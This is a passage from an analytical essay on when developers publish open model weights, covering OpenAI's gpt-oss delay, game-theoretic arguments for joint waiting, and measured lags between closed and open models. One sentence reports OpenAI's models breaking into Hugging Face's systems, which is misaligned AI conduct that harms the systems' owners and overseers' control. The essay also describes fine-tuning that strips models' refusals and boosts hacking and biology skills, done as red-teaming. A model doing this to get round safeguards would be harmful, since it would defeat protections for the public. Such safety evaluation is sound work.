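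Moonshot published Kimi K2 the same day. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) kept a list of that month's other Chinese releases. Alibaba's Qwen team published three large models between 21 and 25 July, Z.ai published two versions of GLM-4.5 on 28 July, and Qwen added three smaller models by the end of the month. He concluded that the best available open-weight models now came from Chinese labs. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, about three weeks later than it had planned in early July.

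### What the malicious fine-tuning study found

On the day of the release, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which describes its researchers' attempt to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

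The researchers compared the biology and hacking versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lost on the rest. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The hacking version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level exercises, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this retraining, the model didn't reach the High threshold in either field.

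The researchers also asked whether the release would make open models as a whole more dangerous in biology. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model they tested, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528. They hadn't retrained the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But they also used only a limited amount of specialist data to train their own model, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of it. The study didn't compare the model's hacking ability with that of other open models.

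### What the delay bought, and what the rivals changed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI included rivals' releases in its assessment. At first, OpenAI compared its model mainly with R1-0528, which SecureBio had also used as the best open model available. When Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the process, OpenAI added them and found that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss on biology tests. It concluded that its own release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

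If this was the Qwen thinking model that Willison lists for 25 July, OpenAI couldn't have tested it before gpt-oss's original release date. Waiting gave OpenAI a stronger model to compare against and a lower estimate of marginal risk, although gpt-oss was no safer. The rivals' releases didn't affect whether gpt-oss reached the High threshold, which is an absolute standard. It's also unclear whether they changed the decision, since a lead of three to five points over R1-0528 might well have seemed acceptable too. The study warns that small steps of this kind can add up.

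OpenAI learned little from how people used the new models. When it published gpt-oss, Kimi K2 had been out for 25 days and the Qwen thinking model for 11, too short a time to reveal much misuse. OpenAI used them mainly as baselines, as Thinking Machines later did with other open models when it assessed Inkling. It did learn from how people had used earlier open releases. According to the study, people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which is one reason OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove its own model's refusals.

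OpenAI also used its testing period to get outside criticism. SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations about the malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on fixing laboratory procedures, wrote a new test whose answers the model couldn't have seen online, and replaced an outdated virology test. It is unclear how much of this happened during the three weeks in July, so we can't attribute all of it to the delay.

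At a discount rate of 5% a year, a three-week delay would reduce the value of a release by about 0.3%. The real loss was probably larger, because models age quickly and users had several new alternatives by August. But OpenAI had already lost the chance to be first with an open reasoning model, and a few more weeks could hardly make that worse. The delay also had option value, because Altman hadn't set a new date and the company could have withheld the weights if the tests had gone badly.

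### Safety or quality?

OpenAI said it postponed the June release because of an unexpected improvement and the July release for safety. Clark called the model "phenomenal" but said the bar for an open release was high, which fits either motive.

Other people suspected that Kimi K2 was the real cause. Gizmodo (2025) reports speculation that OpenAI was afraid of being outshone. It also quotes a post by Yuchen Jin, who had heard that the company found a big problem just before release. OpenAI confirmed neither story. At the end of July, Willison wondered whether OpenAI was partly waiting until its model was notably better than the Chinese ones.

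The timing is weak evidence for the Kimi theory. To react to Kimi K2 on the day it came out, OpenAI would have had to test the model within hours or know about it beforehand. More plausibly, the later Chinese releases made the company less willing to hurry. Yet when gpt-oss came out, OpenAI declined to publish general benchmark comparisons with Chinese models, according to Goldman. If it had waited in order to beat them and had succeeded, it would have had good reason to show that.

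The evidence for the safety explanation is stronger. OpenAI had promised extra testing in March, long before Kimi K2, and it published the tests, the reviewers' criticisms and some of the advice it had rejected. This shows that the safety work was real, but not that it was the only reason for the delay. OpenAI may have wanted the extra time to make the model better as well as safer.

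## The case for waiting together: commitments, standards and required delays

OpenAI could delay gpt-oss even if its rivals didn't wait, because it had little left to lose by releasing later. A developer with more at stake may be able to delay only if its rivals wait too. Supporters of joint waiting accept that competition makes waiting less valuable for a developer acting alone, so they conclude that developers or governments should change the terms of the competition.

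### When firms hold back without an agreement

In Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption game, both firms may adopt late and together without a contract, as long as neither could do better by adopting sooner on its own. That condition does not hold in the earlier numerical case. If both firms adopt together, their best date is year 26, which gives each a payoff of 0.28, but a firm that adopts alone in year 15 gets 0.36.

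The firms in that case earn nothing before they adopt. If each instead has an older product that makes money only until one of them adopts the new technology, the first to adopt ends its own income from the older product as well as its rival's.

| Yearly income from the older product | Best date for adopting together | Payoff from adopting together | Best payoff from breaking away |
|---|---|---|---|
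| 0 | year 26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 0.006 | year 35 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.009 | year 44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Firms keep waiting together only in the last row, where the older product must earn at least about two thirds of what each firm will earn once both have adopted (0.012 a year). Companies that sell access to closed models have this kind of income, because comparable open weights would reduce it whoever published them. A newcomer with no customers has no such income to protect, so it is more likely to release first.

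Even in the last row, the firms will race if each expects the other to release early. A public promise can therefore be useful even if nobody can enforce it, because it helps each firm predict what the other will do.

### Waiting together for test results

Costs in that game fall on a known schedule, so the firms learn nothing by waiting. To include learning, suppose the earlier example of a possibly harmful model has two developers that both want to be first. As before, publishing first without testing is worth 8 on average and coming second is worth 2. If both publish at once, each has an even chance of counting as first, for an expected value of 5.

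If both developers wait one period, test perfectly and publish only if the models are benign, each can expect 9. A developer that publishes immediately while the other waits gets 8, so the two can keep waiting as long as they trust each other. If the tests catch only half of harmful models, each can expect 6.8 from waiting together. Both would still prefer that to the 5 each gets if both publish immediately, but either could get 8 by publishing while the other waits.

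In general, waiting together is worth

4.6 + 4.4q,

where q is the chance that the tests catch a harmful model. If q is below about 0.09, the two should not wait even if they could trust each other completely. If it is above about 0.77, trust is enough. Anywhere in between, both want to wait but neither can count on the other without a rule or a penalty. If existing tests can't show that a model is safe, as Krueger told the Canadian legislators, they probably belong in this middle range.

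### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can release too early even if none of them cares about being first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take the same action and who all want only what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one of them wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

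1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose publishing a model has a true value of −1 and developers' estimates are typically off by 1 in either direction. One developer acting alone would publish by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that somebody publishes rises to 29% with two developers, 58% with five and 82% with ten. This happens even if no developer is biased, because the one who most overestimates the value decides for everybody. With open weights, nobody can reverse that decision.

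These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance of a release would stay at 16%. Developers that use different tests gain the most by comparing results. If five developers averaged their independent estimates and published only if the average was positive, they would release the harmful model 1.3% of the time.

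Developers can also correct for the problem without talking to each other. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high someone's estimate of an action's value should be before they act, assuming good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand. The threshold is zero for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With four developers, using this threshold cuts the chance that somebody publishes the harmful model above from 50% to 9%. If the model's true value were +1 instead, the chance that somebody publishes it would still be 94%. But the rule works only if every developer follows it and knows roughly how many others could publish.

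A third remedy is to let someone else decide. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes how a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangers and seek outside advice, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. Developers could set up a similar joint review, but they should not give every member a veto. If five developers all had to approve a release with a true value of +1, at least one would wrongly block it 58% of the time.

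Past experience doesn't clearly favour Bostrom and colleagues' principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, points out that they concede this. Some people who acted against the majority's judgment were right. The case for deference is stronger when the action is irreversible and the same decision will come up again with better information. Both conditions hold for releasing a model that a developer has only just finished testing.

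### Minimum standards and required delays

Qi uses the release game described earlier to compare government policies. When the first firm to release gets 70% of the market, it releases at 0.38 units of development time, when quality is 32%. The best release time for society is 2.64 units, when quality would be 93%.

A law against releasing any model below 93% restores the best date, because neither firm may release sooner and by then neither gains by developing its model further. A tax equal to the harm each release does is much less effective. It moves the date only from 0.38 to 0.78, because firms are still rewarded for being first.

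Qi's "quality" includes both capability and safety, so a standard for open weights would have to be a narrower safety test that a highly capable model could fail. Somebody also has to write that test, and Qi notes that Europe's standards bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for the EU AI Act's technical standards. Qi also notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may work like a plain delay.

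Qi argues that plain delays do harm. Suppose a firm must announce that its model is finished and then wait 0.19 units of time without changing it. Qi concludes that firms would announce at 0.19 instead of 0.38 to release on the same date as before, and that quality would fall from 32% to 17%.

The proof does not support that conclusion. A required delay postpones the leader's and the follower's income by the same amount, so it multiplies both payoffs by the same factor. That factor cancels when a firm compares leading with following. Firms would therefore still announce at 0.38, and the same model would come out at 0.57.

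Qi expects better models if firms may keep working during the wait. But if a firm may announce an unfinished model, it can announce at 0.19, keep developing the model and release it at 0.38, as it would have without the law. A short delay would then change nothing unless the regulator could tell which models were finished.

In both versions the regulator learns nothing during the wait and releases every model at the end. Qi acknowledges that the result could change if the review filtered out bad models. In the example of the two developers, a waiting period after which both publish regardless is worth 4.6 to each, less than the 5 they get by publishing at once. If the reviewers can refuse harmful models, the value rises by 4.4q, where q is the share of harmful models they catch. The review is worth having if it catches more than about 9% of them.

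Freezing the model helps in a pre-release review because the reviewers test the same files that people will later download. Above all, the regulator needs the authority to block the release, since a delay that must end in release has no option value.

### Promises that rivals can check

Developers could also promise each other to wait. Qi finds that such promises can hold if rivals can see a breach and punish it, and that firms will ignore them otherwise. With the same 70% advantage, two firms that both wait until 2.40 and split the market get 0.36 each. If one firm releases a moment earlier, it gets 0.50. If that breach ends their cooperation and they race to release every later model, each firm can expect about 0.21 per model.

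A company that breaks its promise therefore gains 0.14 once and loses 0.14 on every later model. It should keep the promise if it values all its later models together at least as much as the current one. If its rival has only a one-in-four chance of noticing the breach, it must value the later models at least four times as much as the current one. A company that is short of money, or that expects the next model to settle the race for good, may not value later models that much.

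A promise not to publish weights is easy to check because publication is visible. Rivals can't easily see whether a developer tested a model properly beforehand, or whether it is keeping to a limit on training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed "common limits" on training, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that perplexity as usually measured isn't comparable between companies, because it is averaged over tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so they would look closer to any fixed limit. The proposal allows for other measurements, so developers could correct for this, but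 they would have to agree on the correction first.

Outside inspectors would make hidden breaches easier to notice. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it and asked governments to require the same of its competitors, according to *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026). Sam Altman agreed within hours.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

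Qi reports that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause training or delay new models when its safety measures lagged behind the models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. This objection to waiting alone doesn't count against developers waiting together. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial competition made the risks worse and that developers had to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

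OpenAI instead made part of its policy conditional on what rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may lower its safeguards after confirming that a rival has built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is. The change also may not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and none of these conditions apply to that judgment.

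The clause may not last in its current form. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

A conditional clause can deter a race. In the example of the two developers, when tests catch half of harmful models, a developer that breaks away gets 8 only because the other keeps waiting. If the other had a firm policy of publishing as soon as its rival did, breaking away would yield about 5, less than the 6.8 from waiting together, so neither would break away. The threat has to be quick and believable, and OpenAI's clause is neither, because the company must first confirm what its rival has done and then show that matching it adds little risk. Those conditions make the clause safer but weaken it as a deterrent.

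The same kind of clause can also allow a race to release weights. Suppose six developers have each promised to withhold their weights unless a rival is about to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly believing that one is. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 47%. Once one developer publishes by mistake, the other five have a real reason to follow. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which let the company act on a forecast, was more open to such mistakes than OpenAI's. A company that mistakenly lowers the safeguards on a hosted model can restore them the next day, but it can't take back published weights. A clause about weights should therefore require stricter proof than one about safeguards.

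The threat also does not deter a developer that doesn't mind losing its lead. Other companies' clauses will not stop a chipmaker that publishes weights to sell chips, but the chipmaker's release may still trigger those clauses.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared limits on how capable models may become. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going on. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and says that its own recent pause in training and testing its most capable models hurt it competitively. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or what developers would have to show to pass it. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had predicted that getting all the leading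 developers to agree would be difficult.

Some critics don't want the companies to set the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. An agreement to slow down could help the leader keep its position.

Gold wants a law that would force companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold argues that this would slow the race, and the theory of imitation gives some support to that, because a developer gains less by being first if rivals can build on its model the day it comes out. But the law would also remove the option to learn from hosted access before deciding whether to publish the weights. Developers would have to do all their testing in private.

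### Developers outside the agreement

The strongest objection to joint waiting is that some developers won't take part. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticizes Amodei's essay but agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. Qi raises a similar problem with national standards, because firms may release earlier in countries without them. Open weights make the problem worse, since a file published in one country is available in all of them.

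This objection doesn't mean that an agreement achieves nothing. If members would have published comparable weights at a rate λ_M and outsiders at a rate λ_O, the total without an agreement is λ_M + λ_O. While the members wait, the rate falls to λ_O, and the chance that somebody publishes during a wait of length T is

h = 1 − e^(−λ_O × T).

We again take 95 days as the average time until comparable weights appear when nobody cooperates. The last column of the table uses the earlier result that a developer who wants to be first could wait about 0.86 times the average without doing worse than if it published immediately.

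| Share of expected releases that the agreement prevents | Average time until an outsider publishes | Chance that one publishes within 90 days | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 days | 61% | 82 days |
| Half | 190 days | 38% | 164 days |
| Four fifths | 475 days | 17% | 409 days |

An agreement that covers only half of the expected releases is therefore enough to make a 90-day test worthwhile for a developer that would otherwise publish at once. The chance that an outsider releases first depends on the outsiders' release rate multiplied by the length of the wait, so a partial agreement protects a short delay much better than a long one.

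Outsiders may speed up, however, because an outsider can have the best open model for longer if members hold back. If an agreement covers half of the expected releases and outsiders respond by releasing 50% more often, comparable weights would arrive after 127 days on average instead of 190, and the chance of a release within 90 days would be 51%. Outsiders have less to gain by hurrying if members can finish their review in a few weeks.

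The developers who refuse to join are also likely to be those most confident that release is safe, or least concerned about whether it is. In the example of the unilateralist's curse, suppose that four of the five developers pool their estimates and the fifth stays outside. The chance that somebody publishes the harmful model falls from 58% to 18%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer. If that developer is unusually optimistic, the risk is higher. If the fifth developer joined and its estimates were as good as the others', the risk would fall to 1.3%, so the members should be willing to make large concessions, including relaxing their own rules somewhat, to get the last developer to join.

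## How soon comparable weights appear, and what can be learned first

The calculations with a rival have so far assumed an average wait of 95 days for comparable weights, a figure based on Kimi K3 alone. Other models and tests give waits of two to eight months. A developer that needs 90 days to study its model will probably finish before comparable weights appear if the average wait is eight months, but probably not if it is two.

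### What the measurements count

Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open release, Raschka counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high.

| Open model | Weights published | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
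| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These lags show no clear trend. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. In October 2025, it had estimated about three months. Scores like these are imprecise. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0), which was then eight months old, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which came out three days after Kimi K2.6.

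Government testers have looked specifically at hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also had them attack simulated company networks over many steps. From both kinds of test, it estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests general ability. In December AISI added *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), based on three new, better-defended networks.

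The same open model can be two months behind by one measure and five by another:

| Open model | General ability | Short hacking tasks | Attacks on simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 months (CAISI) | 5 months (AISI) | more than 7 months (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months (AISI, CAISI) | almost 7 months (AISI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 2 months (Raschka) | – | 4 to 5 months (AISI) |

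Part of the disagreement about general ability comes from the choice of tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming. CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test, whose answers no developer could have trained on. On school mathematics contests, where every leading model gets nearly full marks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8. An index that relies heavily on such contests will make open models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

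The estimated lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April, but warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch counted back from October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Counting from the release, as Raschka does, gives a lag of roughly four to six months, which agrees with AISI's estimate.

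Evidence on biology is limited. The safety non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI measured how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions, but not whether its answers were right. OpenAI's gpt-oss allows a rough estimate of the delay. A version retrained on biology roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI published gpt-oss 111 days after launching o3. This is a single comparison from 2025, and experts had deliberately made gpt-oss more dangerous but had not done the same to o3.

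The wait for comparable weights used to be much longer. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release its weights. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, started on a replication that December and published a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size in February 2022. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates Meta's OPT to May 2022 and BLOOM, from a large research collaboration, to that July. Both had versions as large as GPT-3, so comparable weights took about two years to appear, compared with six months for GPT-2. Meta's training log covers only about 11 weeks, so most of the wait came before anyone with enough computing power had started.

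### Why a lag is not an arrival rate

Raschka's figures measure how long before an open model's release the closed frontier had passed that model's score. This is the shortest of the waits that the release ended. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. It also beat the weaker Claude Fable 5, which by Raschka's dates came out around 9 June. Unless another open model had matched Fable 5 sooner, anyone who wanted open weights that good had waited 148 days.

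The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. If open developers caught up to within 64 days once every 80 days, the lag would range from 64 to 144 days and average 104. This may be one reason Epoch's averages are longer than several of Raschka's figures.

The 175-day figure for Ergo overstates the wait. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model, had already been public for four weeks, so only people who wanted an American model had to wait that long.

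These lags also apply to a developer at the closed frontier. For a developer whose model only matches the best open ones, the relevant measure is how often someone publishes a better open model. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's R1-0528 had the highest open score in May 2025. Qwen's thinking model beat it after 58 days, DeepSeek-V3.2 took the lead 129 days later, Kimi K2.5 after another 57 and Kimi K2.6 after another 83. The average time between new leaders was 82 days. But a model can be a substitute without setting a record. GLM-5 came out 15 days after Kimi K2.5 and scored 1.6 points lower, well within the margin of error. For many uses, a developer level with Kimi K2.5 would have had about two weeks before a substitute appeared.

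If three developers work independently and each would take 285 days on average to produce comparable weights, the first will do so in 95 days on average, because their arrival rates add up.

Unreleased models also complicate the count. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached a given score privately before launching a model. Such a developer can start testing before launch, so it has more time than the lag suggests. Open developers have unreleased models too, so a rival whose published model looks six months behind may be about to release its successor.

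### A good general score is not a dangerous capability

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* defines a substitute separately for each capability and points out that a model may be good enough to find software flaws but not to break into a network unaided. The arrival rate of substitutes is therefore specific to each capability.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that Kimi K3 was much weaker at offensive hacking than the best closed models. The testers gave the model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own commands on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

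It did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any part of Irregular's test of long attacks. Closed models began to solve some of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer, though it was less reliable than the closed models over long operations.

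Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within about a month of Kimi K3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it had the missing skill of building complete exploits without human help. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and had announced the first model with this ability, Mythos Preview, in April. Epoch's scores broadly support their finding, with 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Comparable weights for this one capability therefore appeared four to five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

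A developer can also try to remove a dangerous skill before it publishes a model's weights. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI still found the model about as good at attacking networks as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. The cut may have made the model weaker than it would otherwise have been, but it did not widen the gap with the closed frontier much beyond what AISI had measured in July.

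### Who can use the weights on the first day

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. At one byte each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes. A government, a large company or a well-funded criminal group can, within days, get the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends, but a person with a gaming computer can't.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year. Someone who needs to run the model at home may therefore wait several times the 95 days. The earlier calculation assumes that a rival's release reaches everybody at once, which is too pessimistic for such people.

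But paying a company to host an open model is cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with closed models. A hosting company can choose to monitor its customers and ban them. The need for hardware mainly delays people who want to retrain a large model or use it without being monitored.

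### Racing a random arrival

If comparable weights arrive at a constant rate, after m days on average, a study that takes T days has probability e^(−T/m) of finishing before they do. The same formula applies to developers outside an agreement. For a 90-day study, the probability is 25% if the average wait is 64 days, 39% if it is 95 days and 60% if it is 175 days. With the two-year wait at the time of GPT-3, it would have been 88%.

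In the earlier example of a possibly harmful model, publishing at once is worth 8 to the developer that wants to be first. If waiting 90 days loses a tenth of the benefits and the test is perfect, waiting is worth 5.5 to this developer when m is 64 days, 7.5 when it is 95 and 10.5 when it is 175, so it should wait only in the last case. The developer that values the total effect on the world should wait in all three cases, since waiting is worth 9.4 to it even when m is 64. The disagreement over lags therefore matters most to developers that also care about being first.

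A study that can end early is more likely to produce an answer in time than the formula implies. It can stop after one clear failure, which is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but a clean result requires all the tests. If a study takes 90 days on average but is equally likely to produce its answer on any day, the chance of getting the answer before a rival releases comparable weights is m/(m + 90), or 42%, 51% and 66% for the three values of m. Developers can improve their odds by first running the tests most likely to change the decision.

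Real arrivals may also be less random than a constant rate implies. Raschka's five lags average 107 days with a standard deviation of 46. Under a constant rate, the standard deviation would be about as large as the average. A 60-day study would have finished before the release in all five cases, although the formula gives it only a 57% chance in each. A plausible reason is that developers need months to train each new model, so they can't publish a better one right away. But five well-known releases are a small sample, and Raschka's method leaves out weaker models that might have been good enough for some attackers.

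### Racing a known date

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 through its website and API on 16 July and promised the weights within eleven days, by 27 July. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the company did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it unveiled on 23 October with the weights due on 4 November. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which gave rivals similar notice.

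Z.ai delayed releasing weights for safety reasons, while Moonshot AI said it delayed Kimi K3's to settle technical details with hosting companies and the maintainers of open-source software. Whatever the reason for a delay, every other developer can learn from the announcement when comparable weights will appear.

The length of a study matters far more when the developer knows the date on which comparable weights will appear. Suppose again that the developer wants to be first and that waiting loses a tenth of the benefits, which is too much for such a short wait but keeps the figures comparable. If comparable weights arrive at random after 95 days on average, a 10-day study is worth 14.8 and a 12-day study 14.5. If a rival has promised its weights in 11 days, the 10-day study is certain to finish first and is worth 16.2, while the 12-day study is certain to finish second and is worth 2. The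 developer would do better to publish immediately than to run the 12-day study.

The certainty is limited to the rival that made the announcement. Another company may still publish without warning, and the announced date may slip.

### Which studies fit

The time that some actual studies took shows what a developer could hope to learn.

| Study | Days taken | Done within 11 days? | Chance of finishing first if m is 64 | 95 | 175 |
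|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hacking tests of Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI) | 7 | yes | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Security partners' evaluation of GLM-5.3 | 14 | no | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| Full assessment of GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | 22 | no | 71% | 79% | 88% |
| OpenAI's watch for misuse of GPT-2 | about 270 | no | 1% | 6% | 21% |

UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before Kimi K3's weights were due. They could work so quickly because the tests already existed, but they had to leave a lot out. They tested the version Moonshot hosted, which limited what they could run, and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single set of tests.

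CAISI (2026) began evaluating GLM-5.2 only when Z.ai published it on 16 June, and finished on 8 July. The evaluation covered programming, science, mathematics, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking. CAISI did not test a version of the model with its refusals removed, which is the version a determined attacker would use.

Retraining a model to stop refusing takes few examples, so a developer should be able to do it and repeat its most important tests within eleven days. Retraining a model to be more skilled at something dangerous is slower, because somebody has to collect specialist data and build exercises, as OpenAI did with its 264 hacking tasks. This fits into a short window only if everything is prepared beforehand. Outside red-teaming, in which independent experts try to make the model do harm, can also fit if the developer has already signed the contracts and given the experts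 access. Advance preparation improves the odds of finishing before a rival releases, just as a slower rival would. If rivals take 64 days on average to release comparable weights, cutting a study from 90 days to 22 improves those odds more than lengthening the average to 175 days would.

Outsiders often find important uses for a model well after its release. On 29 October, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Epoch AI researchers reported that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A 60-day study has a 39% chance of finishing before comparable weights appear if the mean wait for them (m) is 64 days, and a 71% chance if it is 175 days.

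Observing real misuse takes longest. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), an open-model developer, describes the wave of serious security flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the moment when AI's hacking risks started to materialise. That was six months after Mythos Preview and about two months after GLM-5.3. Lambert also mentions a large theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but doubts that it shows much, because thieves were robbing that industry long before they had such models. Even someone who had waited half a year would have struggled to say which harms came from open weights. Before comparable weights appear, a developer can realistically learn what its model is able to do, but will rarely learn what people would choose to do with it.

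### The data that would settle it

Researchers could estimate the arrival rate properly with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For every closed frontier model, they would need to know when the developer finished training it, when the developer launched it, and when somebody published open weights that did at least as well. They would have to record the last date separately for each dangerous capability. They would also have to include models that nobody has matched yet, because a list of only matched models leaves out the longest waits. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 368 on Raschka's index on 3 December, against 337 for the best open model.

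For biology, testers would have to remove the refusals from each leading open model and compare its practical knowledge with that of closed models whose release dates they know. To find out when people can use a set of weights in practice, someone would have to record when a cheap host first offers the model and when an equally good model can run on a home computer.

Evidence on how fast developers learn is even scarcer, although it is the evidence they could collect most easily. A developer could record what it knew about a model after 7, 14, 30 and 90 days of testing, and whether each finding would have changed its decision to publish. If nearly all the decisive findings came in the first two weeks, a developer would have an 80% chance of getting them in time even if the lag averaged 64 days, and it would hardly matter which measurement of the lag was right. If they came mostly from watching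 how people used a model over nine months, even an average lag of 175 days would be far too short.

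## Whether developers change their timing in response to each other

A developer can use the average wait for comparable weights to estimate its odds of finishing a study before a rival releases, but only if rivals keep to their own schedules. In a preemption game, each developer instead moves its release earlier in response to the others. If rivals don't react, or gain nothing by being first, their releases come at random times, and nothing the developer does will make them come sooner.

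### What being first is worth

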